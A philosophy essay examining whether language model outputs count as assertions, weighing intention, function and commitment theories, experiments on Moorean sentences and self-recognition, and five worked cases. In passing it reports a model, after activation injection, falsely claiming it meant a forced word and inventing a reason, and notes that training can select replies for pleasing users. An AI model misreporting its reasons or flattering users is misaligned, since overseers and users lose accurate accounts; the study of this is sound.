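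Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is similar enough to natural selection to produce functions of this kind. Weights that reduce the loss tend to persist, as traits do when they help an animal reproduce. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training adjusts weights to lower the loss, because in both cases there is a clear difference between doing well and doing badly. They add that a model could represent the world as a means of predicting the next word.

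They illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules or description of the board. A probe could still use the model's activations to classify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. Editing those activations changed which moves the model produced. Training scored the model only on its next move, but tracking the board helped it predict moves, so some of its parts plausibly have the function of tracking the board.

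Williams thinks a base model might similarly have a component for tracking which city is the capital of which country, even though the model's overall task is to produce likely text. If a prompt suggests a writer who is bad at geography, the model might start from the real capital and use it to find a likely mistake. Or it might have no such component and rely directly on which country and city names occur together.

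To find out, Williams suggests adjusting a model's activations to match either real geography or the statistics of place names more closely, and seeing which change improves the model's predictions. Geography and word statistics can differ, since "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". In the nearest experiment so far, Yida Chen and colleagues shifted two models' activations away from a city's true coordinates, and both models became worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that nobody had trained these models for correct answers, so the researchers should have measured whether the answers became less *likely*. They also didn't test the effect of changing how well the activations matched word statistics, for comparison. The experiment is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't show that either model had a component for tracking geography.

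### From the part to the sentence

Even if a base model has such a component, it doesn't follow that the model's sentences about capitals are supposed to be true. When a prompt suggests an ignorant writer, the component may correctly represent Canberra as the capital of Australia while the model writes "Sydney", because such a writer would probably write that. The sentence is then false even though every part of the system has worked properly and the whole has done what its training selected it to do.

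People do this too. Someone who writes multiple-choice questions has to know the right answer to invent good wrong ones. Although their knowledge is supposed to be accurate, a wrong option such as "Sydney" is meant to tempt test-takers.

A sentence can still get a function from the system that produces it. Millikan's example is the chameleon, whose skin rearranges its pigment to match its surroundings. A chameleon may turn a shade that no chameleon has been before, and the new colour still has the function of hiding it, because the colour-changing mechanism is for camouflage. Likewise, a sentence that only a model has ever written can get a function from what the process that produced it is for. But the relevant process is the whole one that leads to the output, and in a base model that process is for producing likely text. A component that tracks capitals is only one step in that process.

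An output might also get a function from the words in it. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) applies Millikan's account of public language to the outputs of language models. On that account, words and sentence forms are social conventions with "stabilizing functions", effects that encourage both speakers and hearers to keep using them in the same way. They have these functions regardless of what a particular speaker is thinking. A base model reproduces the declarative form from human texts, and that form exists because it has often given hearers true beliefs. So perhaps even a base model's sentences have a descriptive function.

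This may help to explain why the sentences are meaningful, but it can't make them assertions. The sound engineer who tests a microphone with "It's raining" also uses a declarative English sentence, with whatever function that form has in the language, but asserts nothing. Millikan herself distinguishes an expression's function in the public language from the function a speaker gives it on a particular occasion, and says the two can conflict. To tell whether a sentence is an assertion, we need to know what it is for on that occasion, not only what sentences of its kind are generally for.

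So if force depends on what an output is for, the next-token prediction argument gives a good reason to deny that a base model's outputs are speech acts, at least when developers trained the model on text they hadn't selected for being true. The purpose of such a model's sentences is to be likely, whatever functions the model's parts have.

### What further training selects for

The argument doesn't apply in the same form to assistant models, because human raters often score their replies partly on honesty or correctness. Williams argues that training on such scores makes false answers less common *because they are false*, which next-token training doesn't do. A model trained on these scores can therefore acquire the task of giving true answers, although it still produces them one token at a time.

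It can acquire this task even where the further training barely changes its answers. Suppose a base model already gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, and the ratings raise this to 0.97. For Graham, a thing can have a function without having beaten any rivals, as long as it persists because of its effects. If the ratings would have stopped the model from answering "Canberra" had that been wrong, then the answer's correctness helps explain why the model still gives it, even though next-token prediction might seem to explain the answer almost completely.

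*Are language models rational?* raises the harder problem that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If most raters think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, their ratings will strengthen the error. Automatic checks have the same limitation, because a program that compares answers with a key will reward an answer that matches a mistake in the key. So an assistant model's answers may seem to be for agreeing with raters and answer keys, much as a base model's sentences are for agreeing with texts.

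However, people choose raters and write answer keys to get correct answers, and they have a reason to fix any mistake they find in a key, whereas nobody has to correct a web page before a base model trains on it. A wrong entry in an answer key is therefore more like a useless blink than a sign of a new function. This defence works only if the ratings follow the truth often enough. If raters usually prefer replies that agree with the user and don't check them, training selects replies for pleasing the user, and calling the criterion "honesty" won't make those replies descriptive. This is presumably why Butlin and Viebahn say only that tuned models *may* meet their requirement.

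Further training also rewards replies for different qualities in different conversations. If a user asks when the museum closes, raters may prefer the reply "The museum closes at five" because it is correct, but if a user asks for a scene in a play, they may prefer the same line because it suits the character. The same model could then produce that sentence with a descriptive function in the first conversation but not in the second. A defender of the argument would have to show that training didn't select for truth in the kind of conversation at issue, which doesn't follow from the model having begun as a next-token predictor.

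### What people use the outputs for

Training may not be the only relevant history. Williams and Bayne observe that many of the ways people use chatbots depend on the outputs being informative often enough, and that this helps explain why chatbots continue to exist. This resembles Graham's account of human assertion, in which speakers keep asserting because hearers keep benefiting from it. If a company keeps offering a chatbot because customers find its answers accurate, the answers could acquire a descriptive function even if no rater ever scored them for truth.

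*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) goes further by dropping the appeal to history. It argues that an AI system has a function if people design, deploy or use it to perform that function. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions therefore has that function, even if it was trained only on next-token prediction. The system's parts get their functions from what they contribute to the system's purpose, whether or not anyone knows about them. Roman concrete, for example, lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but forming them was still a function of those minerals because the Romans wanted concrete that would withstand the sea.

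The paper is about what a model's internal states represent, not about assertion, but its account of function would block the argument for base models too. If a museum connected a base model to its website to answer visitors, the answers would be supposed to be true, whatever the model's training had selected for. But this account makes functions very easy to acquire. WD-40 would acquire the function of loosening bolts as soon as anyone bought a can to do that. A visitor who used a base model to settle a bet about Australia would temporarily give it a descriptive function, and it would be strange if this were enough to turn its text into assertions.

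No account of function makes a descriptive function sufficient for assertion. Honey bees perform a "waggle dance" that tells their hive mates where to find food. Graham says the dance has the function of inducing "true belief" (the quotation marks are Graham's) about where the food is, and treats it as a close relative of human assertion rather than an instance of it. Assertions share a descriptive function with a bee's dance and a grocer's inventory. Butlin and Viebahn therefore deny that even models tuned for correctness can assert, because they think nobody can sanction such a model for getting things wrong.

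## If force depends on rules and commitments

Butlin and Viebahn's sanction requirement comes from theories on which an utterance is an assertion because a rule applies to it or because its speaker becomes answerable for its truth. None of these theories includes a condition on how the speaker came up with the words.

### Rules and moves in a game

The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed in the 1990s that a single rule governs assertion:

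*One must: assert p only if one knows p.*

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a rule like this can define assertion. A speaker asserts that p if and only if, in saying p, she is subject to the rule. She can be subject to the rule without obeying it. A clerk who guesses that the museum closes at five and says so breaks the rule but still makes an assertion. The sound engineer who says "It's raining" in a windowless room also doesn't know whether it is raining, but breaks no rule because the rule doesn't apply to microphone tests.

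Philosophers disagree about whether the rule requires knowledge. One argument that it does is that it sounds wrong to tell someone flatly "Your ticket did not win" when the only evidence is that the lottery had a great many tickets. Others think the rule requires only truth, belief or justification. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of Stella, a teacher who firmly believes in creationism but recognises that the evidence favours evolution. It seems proper for Stella to tell her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she doesn't believe it. If Lackey is right, an assertion can be proper even when the speaker doesn't believe it.

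Williamson proposed a rule "conceived by analogy with the rules of a game" (quoted in Marsili). A chess player can castle only where the rules of chess are in force. If a cat knocks a king and a rook onto the right squares of an abandoned board, nobody has castled. The philosopher Peter Pagin, whom Williams and Bayne quote, draws the parallel with assertion: nobody can assert anything unless the norm of assertion is in force and applies to the utterance.

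Suppose engineers train a chess program only to predict the next move in records of human games, and then enter it in a tournament. When the program castles, the move counts just as it would if the program had compared thousands of possible continuations. The rules restrict where the pieces may go, not how a player picks a move. If assertion is like chess in this respect, a model's training objective doesn't affect whether its sentences are assertions.

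However, the comparison doesn't show that language model outputs *are* assertions. The tournament's organisers agreed to apply the rules to the program's moves. It is much less clear that anyone has made a chatbot subject to the rule of assertion, or what doing so would involve.

Pagin himself criticises these theories, and gives some of his reasons in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, written with Marsili. Chess players rarely disagree about the rules, and can look them up when they do, whereas philosophers have argued for decades about the rule of assertion. People also seem to recognise an utterance as an assertion before they evaluate it, without having decided that a rule applies. The deeper problem is explaining what puts a norm of assertion in force for a speaker. It might be a tacit agreement, a fact about assertion that holds whatever speakers think,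 or something in each speaker's mind, and Pagin and Marsili find difficulties with all three. Until a defender of the knowledge rule settles this, we can't use the rule to decide whether a chatbot asserts anything.

### Answering for a claim

Other philosophers start from how an assertion changes the speaker's standing with other people. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that asserting makes a speaker liable to legal or moral penalties if the claim is false, unless there is a good excuse. Robert Brandom focuses on what happens next in the conversation. When the clerk tells a visitor that the museum closes at five, she commits herself to defending the claim against reasonable challenges, perhaps by pointing to the sign on the door. She also authorises the visitor to repeat it and draw conclusions from it, such as that arriving at six would be pointless. If a friend doubts the visitor's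 word, the visitor can refer the friend to the clerk, who has to withdraw the claim if she can't defend it. Brandom calls this practice the game of giving and asking for reasons.

Brandom also says that people can appraise an assertion in two ways. They can ask whether the clerk was entitled to say that the museum closes at five, and whether it does close at five. If she relied on a sign that went out of date that morning, she was entitled to say it even though it was false.

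How a speaker arrived at a sentence can affect whether she was entitled to say it. Suppose a visitor asks the tour guide who tells people whatever she predicts they expect to hear how she knows that Madrid is the capital of Spain. "I thought you'd expect me to say so" is a bad answer because she did make the claim and can't support it. Similarly, if a chatbot produced its sentence about the museum only because the words were likely, it doesn't know when the museum closes. If the knowledge rule applies to the chatbot, the chatbot has broken it, and only something that asserts can break it. To show that the rule doesn't apply, we need an argument about something other than prediction.

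*Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that language models conform to regularities but don't respond to norms, because their performance rests on statistics rather than on taking part in practices of commitment. It relies on Brandom's criticism of regularism, the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly.

The distinction between regularities and norms is sound. A planet keeps to its orbit, but it can't make a mistake. Calling the regularities "statistical" adds little, though. A hand-written program that displays opening hours also behaves regularly without being accountable to anyone, and children who learn many statistical regularities in speech grow into people who are accountable for what they say. A system's statistical origins therefore don't settle whether it takes part in the practice of making commitments and being held to them, which is what force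 depends on in this view.

### Having something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn give a more specific reason for denying that chatbots take part, which is that nobody can sanction them. Williams and Bayne set out three conditions that an asserter has to meet to be open to sanction:

1. Its conversational partners keep track of its credibility.
2. It is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for it.

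The museum clerk meets all three conditions. Visitors remember whether her information was right, this makes her careful, and she would suffer if nobody trusted her. Butlin and Viebahn accept that chatbots meet the first condition, since users can learn how reliable a given chatbot is. Some chatbots might meet the second, because people's judgements of their credibility shaped them during post-training. So the part of training that is relevant here, post-training, counts in favour of treating chatbot outputs as assertions.

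According to Butlin and Viebahn, current chatbots fail the third condition. Something that can lose out must have interests, and they think having interests probably requires being conscious or caring about some properties of oneself or one's environment. They see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either requirement.

To show why the third condition is necessary, they imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After a certain number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It arguably meets the first two conditions, but it seems absurd to say that it asserts the room is at 20 degrees, or that pressing the button punishes it.

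Williams and Bayne share the intuition about the thermometer but explain it differently. It can't defend or explain its readings, it doesn't switch between claiming and, say, pretending, and it doesn't understand its readings in any robust sense. They think that if we gave it these abilities one by one, we would become less sure that it was nothing like an asserter. The example does show that the first two conditions aren't enough, but their reply is fair because the thermometer lacks so much else that we can't tell whether it fails to assert because it has no interests.

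Butlin and Viebahn require only that a speaker can be worse off when nobody believes him, not that he has something to lose each time he speaks. A man who gives a stranger false directions an hour before leaving town for good has still told her something, but he isn't a counterexample, because he has that capacity. It is hard to say who is worse off when users stop trusting a chatbot. The company that sells it loses money, but it doesn't follow that anything bad has happened to the chatbot.

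In the conference talk *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, Schlangen (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the idea of commitment. He argues that something is a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences for someone. Consequences of the right kind require an individual with reasons to care for itself, so he concludes that only persons can assert. A chatbot's owners can restore it from a backup, and it isn't clear whether the individual would be the model or a single run of it.

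Schlangen calls what chatbots do *assertion′* (with a prime mark). It can give a hearer a belief, but it doesn't entitle the hearer to rely on a speaker's commitment. If a user tells a friend the closing time a chatbot gave and the friend challenges it, the user can't pass the challenge back to the chatbot, as a visitor could to a clerk. Schlangen considers giving models recognisable names and imposing consequences for bad replies, such as retraining the models or no longer using them, but he thinks this would produce only a semblance of accountability.

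His argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. His list of what belongs to a human person includes a body, an aesthetic sense and a self-image that depends on relations with others. But a being could surely suffer from losing people's trust without an aesthetic sense. The argument requires only a being that can be worse off, which is close to Butlin and Viebahn's third condition.

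Löhr points out in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that speakers owe their commitments to particular people. If the clerk gives the wrong closing time, she owes an apology to the visitor she misled. Löhr imagines a future digital assistant that tells its user in Amsterdam that a film starts at 8 p.m., but that is the starting time in Hong Kong. The user then looks for someone who owes them an apology. Löhr argues that the company can't count as the speaker, and the assistant doesn't seem capable of responsibility. So either chatbots don't really speak, or we should broaden our notion of responsibility to include them. He prefers the second option because he thinks we would otherwise have no language for describing our dealings with chatbots.

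But if nobody told the user anything, we should also expect there to be nobody to blame. Someone who trusts an outdated label on a bottle may find no person at fault, and that is no reason to hold the label responsible. Lacking a better vocabulary is inconvenient, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has taken on a commitment.

### Giving one's word

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that models lack the cooperativeness that assertion requires. On this account, to assert something is to give one's word, and so to exercise an ability to pass on knowledge in the way that people do when they work together to find something out. The argument goes as follows:

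1. A cooperative speaker has *discursive respect*, a disposition to give proper weight to the hearer's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. Asserting requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
4. So present-day language models can't assert anything.

Liars aren't counterexamples to the third step. They have the ability to cooperate and use it to seem trustworthy.

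Almotahari's defence of the second step is unusual because it starts from what we owe to chatbots. He argues that in a joint activity whose success depends on cooperation, people who benefit from a partner's respect ought to return it, since otherwise they are taking advantage. You owe a person an explanation or an apology if you walk away while they are in the middle of a sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is replying. If the chatbot had discursive respect for you, you would owe it respect in return, so Almotahari concludes that it has none. Some people do feel that they should be polite to chatbots, which he compares to gamers' discomfort at mistreating a virtual dog that they know isn't real.

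Most readers will probably agree about the tab, but the example doesn't clearly support the second step. Perhaps closing the tab is harmless just because nothing can harm the chatbot. Almotahari suggests something similar, that models may lack a claim to respect because they can't suffer the kind of harm that disrespect does to people. But a system might give a user's goal all the weight it should even if nothing could hurt it. To rule this out, one has to assume that a cooperative speaker must be something others can wrong. With that assumption, Almotahari's argument depends on vulnerability, as Butlin and Viebahn's does, and very little on how well the chatbot serves its users.

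As additional support for the second step, Almotahari says that models learn from their training objective to produce plausible continuations, whether or not they are correct. This fits base models but not assistant models whose training rewarded correct answers, and the argument from reciprocity doesn't depend on this claim.

Almotahari also uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for one particular way of passing on knowledge. Very young children don't assert in this sense, but Almotahari accepts that they do in the everyday sense, which covers any broadly declarative speech act. So even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a chatbot merely produces text, because the chatbot might still assert in the everyday sense, as a three-year-old does.

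### Behaving like an asserter

Williams and Bayne think chatbots' behaviour gives some reason to take them seriously as asserters. Advanced chatbots defend what they say when users challenge it, explain their reasons, mostly avoid immediately contradicting themselves, and withdraw claims that turn out to be unsupported. Thermometers, clocks and recorded announcements do none of these things. On Brandom's account, asserters commit themselves to doing them.

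This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the training texts contain many examples of people defending and withdrawing claims, which a chatbot could imitate. It also concerns what chatbots do, whereas a commitment is about what a speaker ought to do. A clerk who gives visitors the wrong closing time and refuses to withdraw it is still committed to it, which is why they can complain. And a chatbot that apologises as readily for a correct answer as for a wrong one isn't responding to reasons. The evidence would be stronger if a chatbot gave way to good objections and resisted bad ones.

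Williams and Bayne take the mixed result on Butlin and Viebahn's three conditions as further evidence that chatbots are proto-asserters. They compare a chatbot that responds to correction with a toddler who learns that the animal in a picture is a rhinoceros, not a dinosaur.

An experiment from October 2026 tested more directly whether models are sensitive to a norm of assertion. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that people who assert that it is raining represent themselves as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that they do. The absurdity comes from the act of asserting, so it should disappear when someone says the same words without asserting them.

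Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models, 11 with open weights and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without reasoning before it answered. From 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", they built three kinds of sentence. Moorean sentences ended with "but I don't believe that", coherent ones with "but that's okay", and contradictions with "but it isn't". The models were told that someone had sincerely said one of these sentences, and judged whether it made sense. Except for Haiku when it reasoned first, they accepted coherent sentences most often, then Moorean ones, then contradictions, which is also how people rank them. Rewording the Moorean sentences generally didn't make the models accept them more often.

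The researchers then kept the words the same and changed what Robin was doing. In the new story, a teacher asks each student to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." As a control, she instead says "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half isn't on the worksheet. The table shows how far the new setting changed the share of sentences that models accepted, in percentage points:

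| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean sentence, first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

Most models distinguished asserting a sentence from reading the same sentence aloud, so they hadn't just learned that sentences of this shape are bad. A test for force needs this kind of contrast, although here the models were judging Robin's utterances rather than producing their own.

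In the second part of the study, Zheng and colleagues asked whether the models' judgements came from reasoning about the speaker. They described 12 situations Robin might be in. For each one, a model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four things: that a statement is true, that it is false, that she doesn't know, or the Moorean sentence. The researchers call these ratings the model's "speaker". Separately, the model acted as a "listener", rating how likely each situation was given what Robin had said.

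Suppose Robin has good engineering evidence that a skywalk is safe but believes it is unsafe. If people should assert only what they believe, she may say it is unsafe. If they should assert only what their evidence supports, she may say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it." Most of the models' speakers fitted the belief norm best, and nearly all of them allowed Robin to say the skywalk was unsafe. The K2 family fitted both norms equally well when it reasoned before answering.

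As listeners, the models often failed to apply the norm they followed as speakers. Zheng and colleagues looked at the situations in which a model, as speaker, would never use the Moorean sentence, and counted how often the same model, as listener, still treated it as possible that Robin was in one of them. The rate ranged from 2% to 34% across model families without reasoning, and from 27% to 58% with it. The written reasoning suggests an explanation, since Claude Haiku and the Qwen models named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning texts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its judgement, and that larger models may behave differently.

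The finding that models follow a belief norm when they speak rests on ratings of what Robin would say. The study didn't test whether the models' own replies to users match anything they believe. A model could accurately predict what a speaker who follows the norm would say without following the norm itself.

Even if a model's own replies always conformed to the norm, that wouldn't show that the norm binds it. Suppose two people eat no meat, one because she promised her daughter and the other because he dislikes the taste. If both eat a steak tomorrow, only she has broken a promise. Similarly, a model could say only what it believes without owing it to anyone to do so. Breaking a norm also doesn't show that a speaker is free of it, since liars break the norm of assertion but are still subject to it.

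Conformity to the norm matters more if speakers must understand the norm to be bound by it. Williams and Bayne suggest that an implicit grasp may be enough, and the reading test is some evidence that models have one. The mismatch between speakers and listeners is evidence against this, because a model that grasped what assertion requires of people should apply that requirement when interpreting them. On Butlin and Viebahn's view, even better results on such tests wouldn't be enough, because a model could understand the norm perfectly and still lose nothing by breaking it.

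## Judging particular outputs: five worked cases

"It only predicts the next token, so it didn't tell you anything" may be true of one output and false of another, because different facts matter on different theories of assertion. To judge a particular output, it helps to take five steps in order:

1. *Name the system.* A bare network only returns probabilities. A base model with a generation loop continues text, an assistant model answers users, and sometimes a person takes a model's words and uses them.
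2. *Say what "predicts" means.* It may refer to the training objective, the form of the output, the process inside the network or everything the running system does.
3. *Name the denial.* A critic may deny that the output is language, that it has literal meaning, that the model performs a speech act or that anyone does.
4. *Name the theory of force.* An utterance may get its force from the speaker's intentions and beliefs, from what it is for, or from rules and commitments.
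5. *Draw the conclusion*, for this output and on this theory.

People who use familiar slogans often skip some of these steps. "Stochastic parrot" and "next-token predictor" are different complaints, though they sound alike. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber point out that a real parrot copies sounds and doesn't predict words, while a system that predicts words might in principle be sensitive to their meaning. Someone who uses both phrases should say whether they object to the prediction or to a lack of meaning.

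The first four verdicts in the table are about whether the model asserts anything, and the fifth is about who makes the assertion. All five assume that the words have literal meaning. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a model's outputs have none, the model asserts nothing in any of these cases, and the fourth step is unnecessary.

| Output | Intentions and beliefs | What the output is for | Rules and commitments |
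|---|---|---|---|
| A base model adds "Neil Armstrong" | Probably not | No, unless developers chose the training text for being true | Probably not |
| An assistant model answers "Burundi" | Open | Possibly, if training rewarded correct answers | No, if a speaker must have something to lose; otherwise open |
| The same assistant writes a false sentence in a story | No | No | No |
| A developer starts an answer and the model finishes it | Developer's words: no. Model's words: open | Developer's words: no. Model's words: possibly | Developer's words: no. Model's words: as for "Burundi" |
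| A person sends a suggested sentence | The sender asserts it, if the sender meant to send it | The sender asserts it | The sender asserts it |

### A base model names an astronaut

Someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and a base model adds "Neil Armstrong". A quiz contestant who finishes the host's sentence with the same two words has given an answer, so the fact that the person typed most of the sentence doesn't settle whether the model's output is a speech act.

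If force depends on what an output is for, the training objective nearly decides the case, because the function of the model's words is to be likely, even though they are also true here. If assertion requires intentions, the objective gives us only some reason to doubt that the model has the right ones. If assertion requires commitments, the objective is irrelevant, but the model still has no standing with anyone that it could lose by being wrong. A museum that put this base model on its website, without changing the weights, might become answerable for what visitors read there.

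### An assistant answers a question about Rwanda

Alice asks an assistant model which country lies south of Rwanda, and it replies that Burundi does. Shanahan has Alice ask BOT the same question. If BOT's model has had no further training, its reply continues a conversation its developers began in a hidden prompt, and the verdict should be much the same as for "Neil Armstrong".

The assistant model is a harder case because of its post-training. On theories that require intentions, the verdict depends on whether post-training produced something that works like an intention to inform Alice, which the evidence so far doesn't settle. If force depends on function, the reply has a descriptive function if training rewarded correct answers to questions like hers, but that alone doesn't make it an assertion. Butlin and Viebahn would still say that the model asserts nothing, because nobody can sanction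 it, while Williams and Bayne would call it a proto-asserter. Next-token prediction can't settle the case on any of these theories, because it was only one stage of the model's training.

Even if the model asserts nothing, Alice may still have learned something from it. Almotahari imagines an enthusiast answering the objection that models have no intentions by calling a chatbot's answers "quasi-assertions". The enthusiast could add that a speaker's attitudes may make no difference to how a hearer gets knowledge from the words. Almotahari rejects this view, but it shows that an answer the model didn't assert isn't necessarily useless as a source of information.

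### The same assistant writes a story

A user asks the assistant for an adventure story, and the story begins, "Rwanda had no neighbour to the south but the sea." The sentence is false, but because the user asked for fiction, the model doesn't assert it on any of the three kinds of theory. A novelist who wrote it wouldn't intend readers to believe it. Raters who judge stories have no reason to mark it down for inaccuracy, and a reader who demanded that the writer withdraw it would have misunderstood what a story is. If the next sentence gave Rwanda's real capital, that normally wouldn't be an assertion either.

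The training objective can't explain any difference in force between the story and the reply about Burundi, because the same weights and generation loop produced both. Someone who accepts the next-token prediction argument can reply that there is no difference to explain, since neither output is a speech act. Williams and Bayne think this is hard to reconcile with how researchers talk. Researchers who worry about "hallucination" assume that models present some falsehoods *as facts*, and they worry less about falsehoods in a story a user requested.

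That is a good reason to think the two outputs differ, but they may not differ in force. Neither a stopped clock nor a clock painted on a stage set asserts what time it is, but the stopped clock misleads people because they rely on it. The story and the reply may likewise differ in how readers rely on them.

### A developer writes half of the answer

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide to older models, explains how a developer can write the start of the model's reply. In its example, a user asks Claude for its favourite colour. The developer supplies an opening that ends "if I had to pick, it would be green because", and the model continues from there. Another Anthropic documentation page covers this technique under the heading "Putting words in Claude's mouth". Newer Claude models no longer support it, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably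 across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software release note. The case is still useful because the developer and the model each produce part of the same sentence.

The model didn't produce the words about green, so it didn't assert them. The developer probably didn't either, since the "I" in the sentence isn't the developer, who is more like a speechwriter. The model's continuation gets the same verdicts as the reply about Burundi, but here the model is giving a reason for somebody else's choice. A person in that position could object that she had never picked green. If assertion requires intentions, it matters whether a model can distinguish its own words from words someone has inserted.

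There is some evidence that assistant models can. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Meta's assistant model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct its own answers to 20 prompts and the answers of four other models. They measured the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is low when a few tokens get nearly all the probability. Entropy was substantially lower on the model's own answers. The base version showed almost no difference. When they tested all five assistant models on one another's answers, each had its lowest entropy on its own. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion weights and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

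A model might simply find its own style easy to predict without identifying who wrote the text, so a further experiment is more relevant. G. and Lindsey told the Llama model to answer a question and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. When they asked it to think of a food and inserted "Haggis is", the model tended to report the insertion. They then replaced the information it had stored while reading the question with information from a prompt that asked it to describe haggis. The inserted words now matched the stored information, and the model mostly stopped reporting them. Across five topics, the probability that it reported an insertion fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth. The model seems to have compared its answer with something like a plan that it formed while reading the question.

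*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced the reply to be a random word. When they asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called the word an accident. If they added a representation of the word to the model's activations from before the forced reply, the model more often claimed it had meant the word and made up a reason. Adding the representation after the reply did not have this effect.

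On theories that say speech acts require intentions, these results support treating the developer's words and the model's words differently. But planning to write about haggis isn't the same as intending to tell anyone about it. And since researchers can get a model to say it chose a word that it didn't, we shouldn't rely on what it says it meant.

The contrast between the base and assistant versions of Llama also shows that a model's training can be evidence of whether its outputs are speech acts. But the relevant stage is post-training, which a critic who mentions only next-token prediction leaves out.

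### A person sends a suggested sentence

In an example from Robertson et al. (2021), a friend emails Jordan to ask about meeting for coffee, and the software suggests three replies: "Why not?", "Sure, what time?" and "Nope." If displaying a reply were the same as giving it, the software would have both accepted and declined the invitation. At most, it has suggested replies, and the friend has no answer until Jordan sends one.

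Suppose Jordan accepts, and autocomplete then offers the sentence "I'm free after three." Jordan reads it, wants the friend to believe it, and sends it. Jordan has asserted it on all three kinds of theory. Jordan intends to inform the friend, the message's function is to inform the friend, and if Jordan is busy until six, the friend can complain to Jordan. None of the theories has a condition on who composed the sentence, so it makes no difference whether the developers trained autocomplete to predict words or wrote all its suggestions by hand. People also make assertions with sentences they copy from a lawyer's draft or a printed card.

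It matters whether Jordan meant to send the sentence. Suppose Jordan accepts the suggestion by accident and sends the email without looking. Jordan hasn't asserted anything about being free on an intention theory, but may have on a commitment theory, because a friend who turns up at three could reasonably complain. This disagreement is about Jordan, and it would be the same if the sentence had come from a printed card.

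Composing a sentence and asserting it also raise different questions of credit. Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Without Writing*, report broad agreement, for example among medical publishers, that language models can't count as authors, but no consensus on whether the people who write with them do. Jordan may deserve no credit as the author of "I'm free after three" and still be the person who asserted it.

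It is less clear whether the company behind the chatbot asserts the reply about Burundi. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy. Williams and Bayne describe an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for what she says to the shopkeeper. Jordan's case is clearer because Jordan approved the exact words, whereas nobody at the company saw the reply about Burundi before Alice did.

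A company might still endorse in advance whatever its system produces. Green and Michel imagine a police department that implicitly endorses every traffic fine its AI system issues. Williams and Bayne accept that the department is a plausible speaker, but they think no one usually fills that role in conversations with general-purpose chatbots.

### How such judgements go wrong

Five mistakes are common, and each has a recognisable sign.

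- *Sliding from objective to behaviour.* The sign is a claim about training followed directly by a claim about what the model is doing now. G. and Lindsey examined OLMo-3, an openly available model, after each stage of its training. The base version processed its own text much like other models' text. A difference appeared after training on example conversations, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Developers commonly use the same loss formula for that stage as for the base model, so we couldn't have predicted the change from the formula.

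- *Letting "just" do the arguing.* Cross the word out of "It just predicts tokens, so it asserted nothing." If the argument now seems to lack a step, "just" was hiding the premise that nothing can both predict tokens and assert.

- *Using a test that humans also fail.* The sign is that nobody has asked how people would do. Grzankowski and colleagues describe experiments in which people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". Many later report confidently that "sleep" was on the list, although it wasn't. Language models may produce some falsehoods in a similar way but, as with the Moses illusion, people who make the mistake have still asserted something.

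- *Choosing the theory of force after the verdict.* The sign is a standard that changes from case to case. Someone might deny that the assistant told Alice anything because it lacks Grice's intentions, and then count Jordan's accidental email as an assertion because Jordan is answerable for it. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a similar danger with belief. If believing something includes feeling uncomfortable when the evidence goes against it, models may easily fail to qualify. If it takes only a few simple choices that depend on the circumstances, even a chess computer may qualify. Anyone can get the verdict they want by adjusting the definition.

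- *Taking the failure of the argument as proof that the model asserts.* The sign is a case for assertion that consists entirely of objections to the case against it. Almotahari quotes someone who asks why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it, but not when a computer makes it over the same loudspeaker. That is a fair challenge to anyone who denies that the computer asserts anything, but it gives no reason to think that it does. Other arguments against assertion by models, such as Almotahari's own, don't depend on next-token prediction at all.
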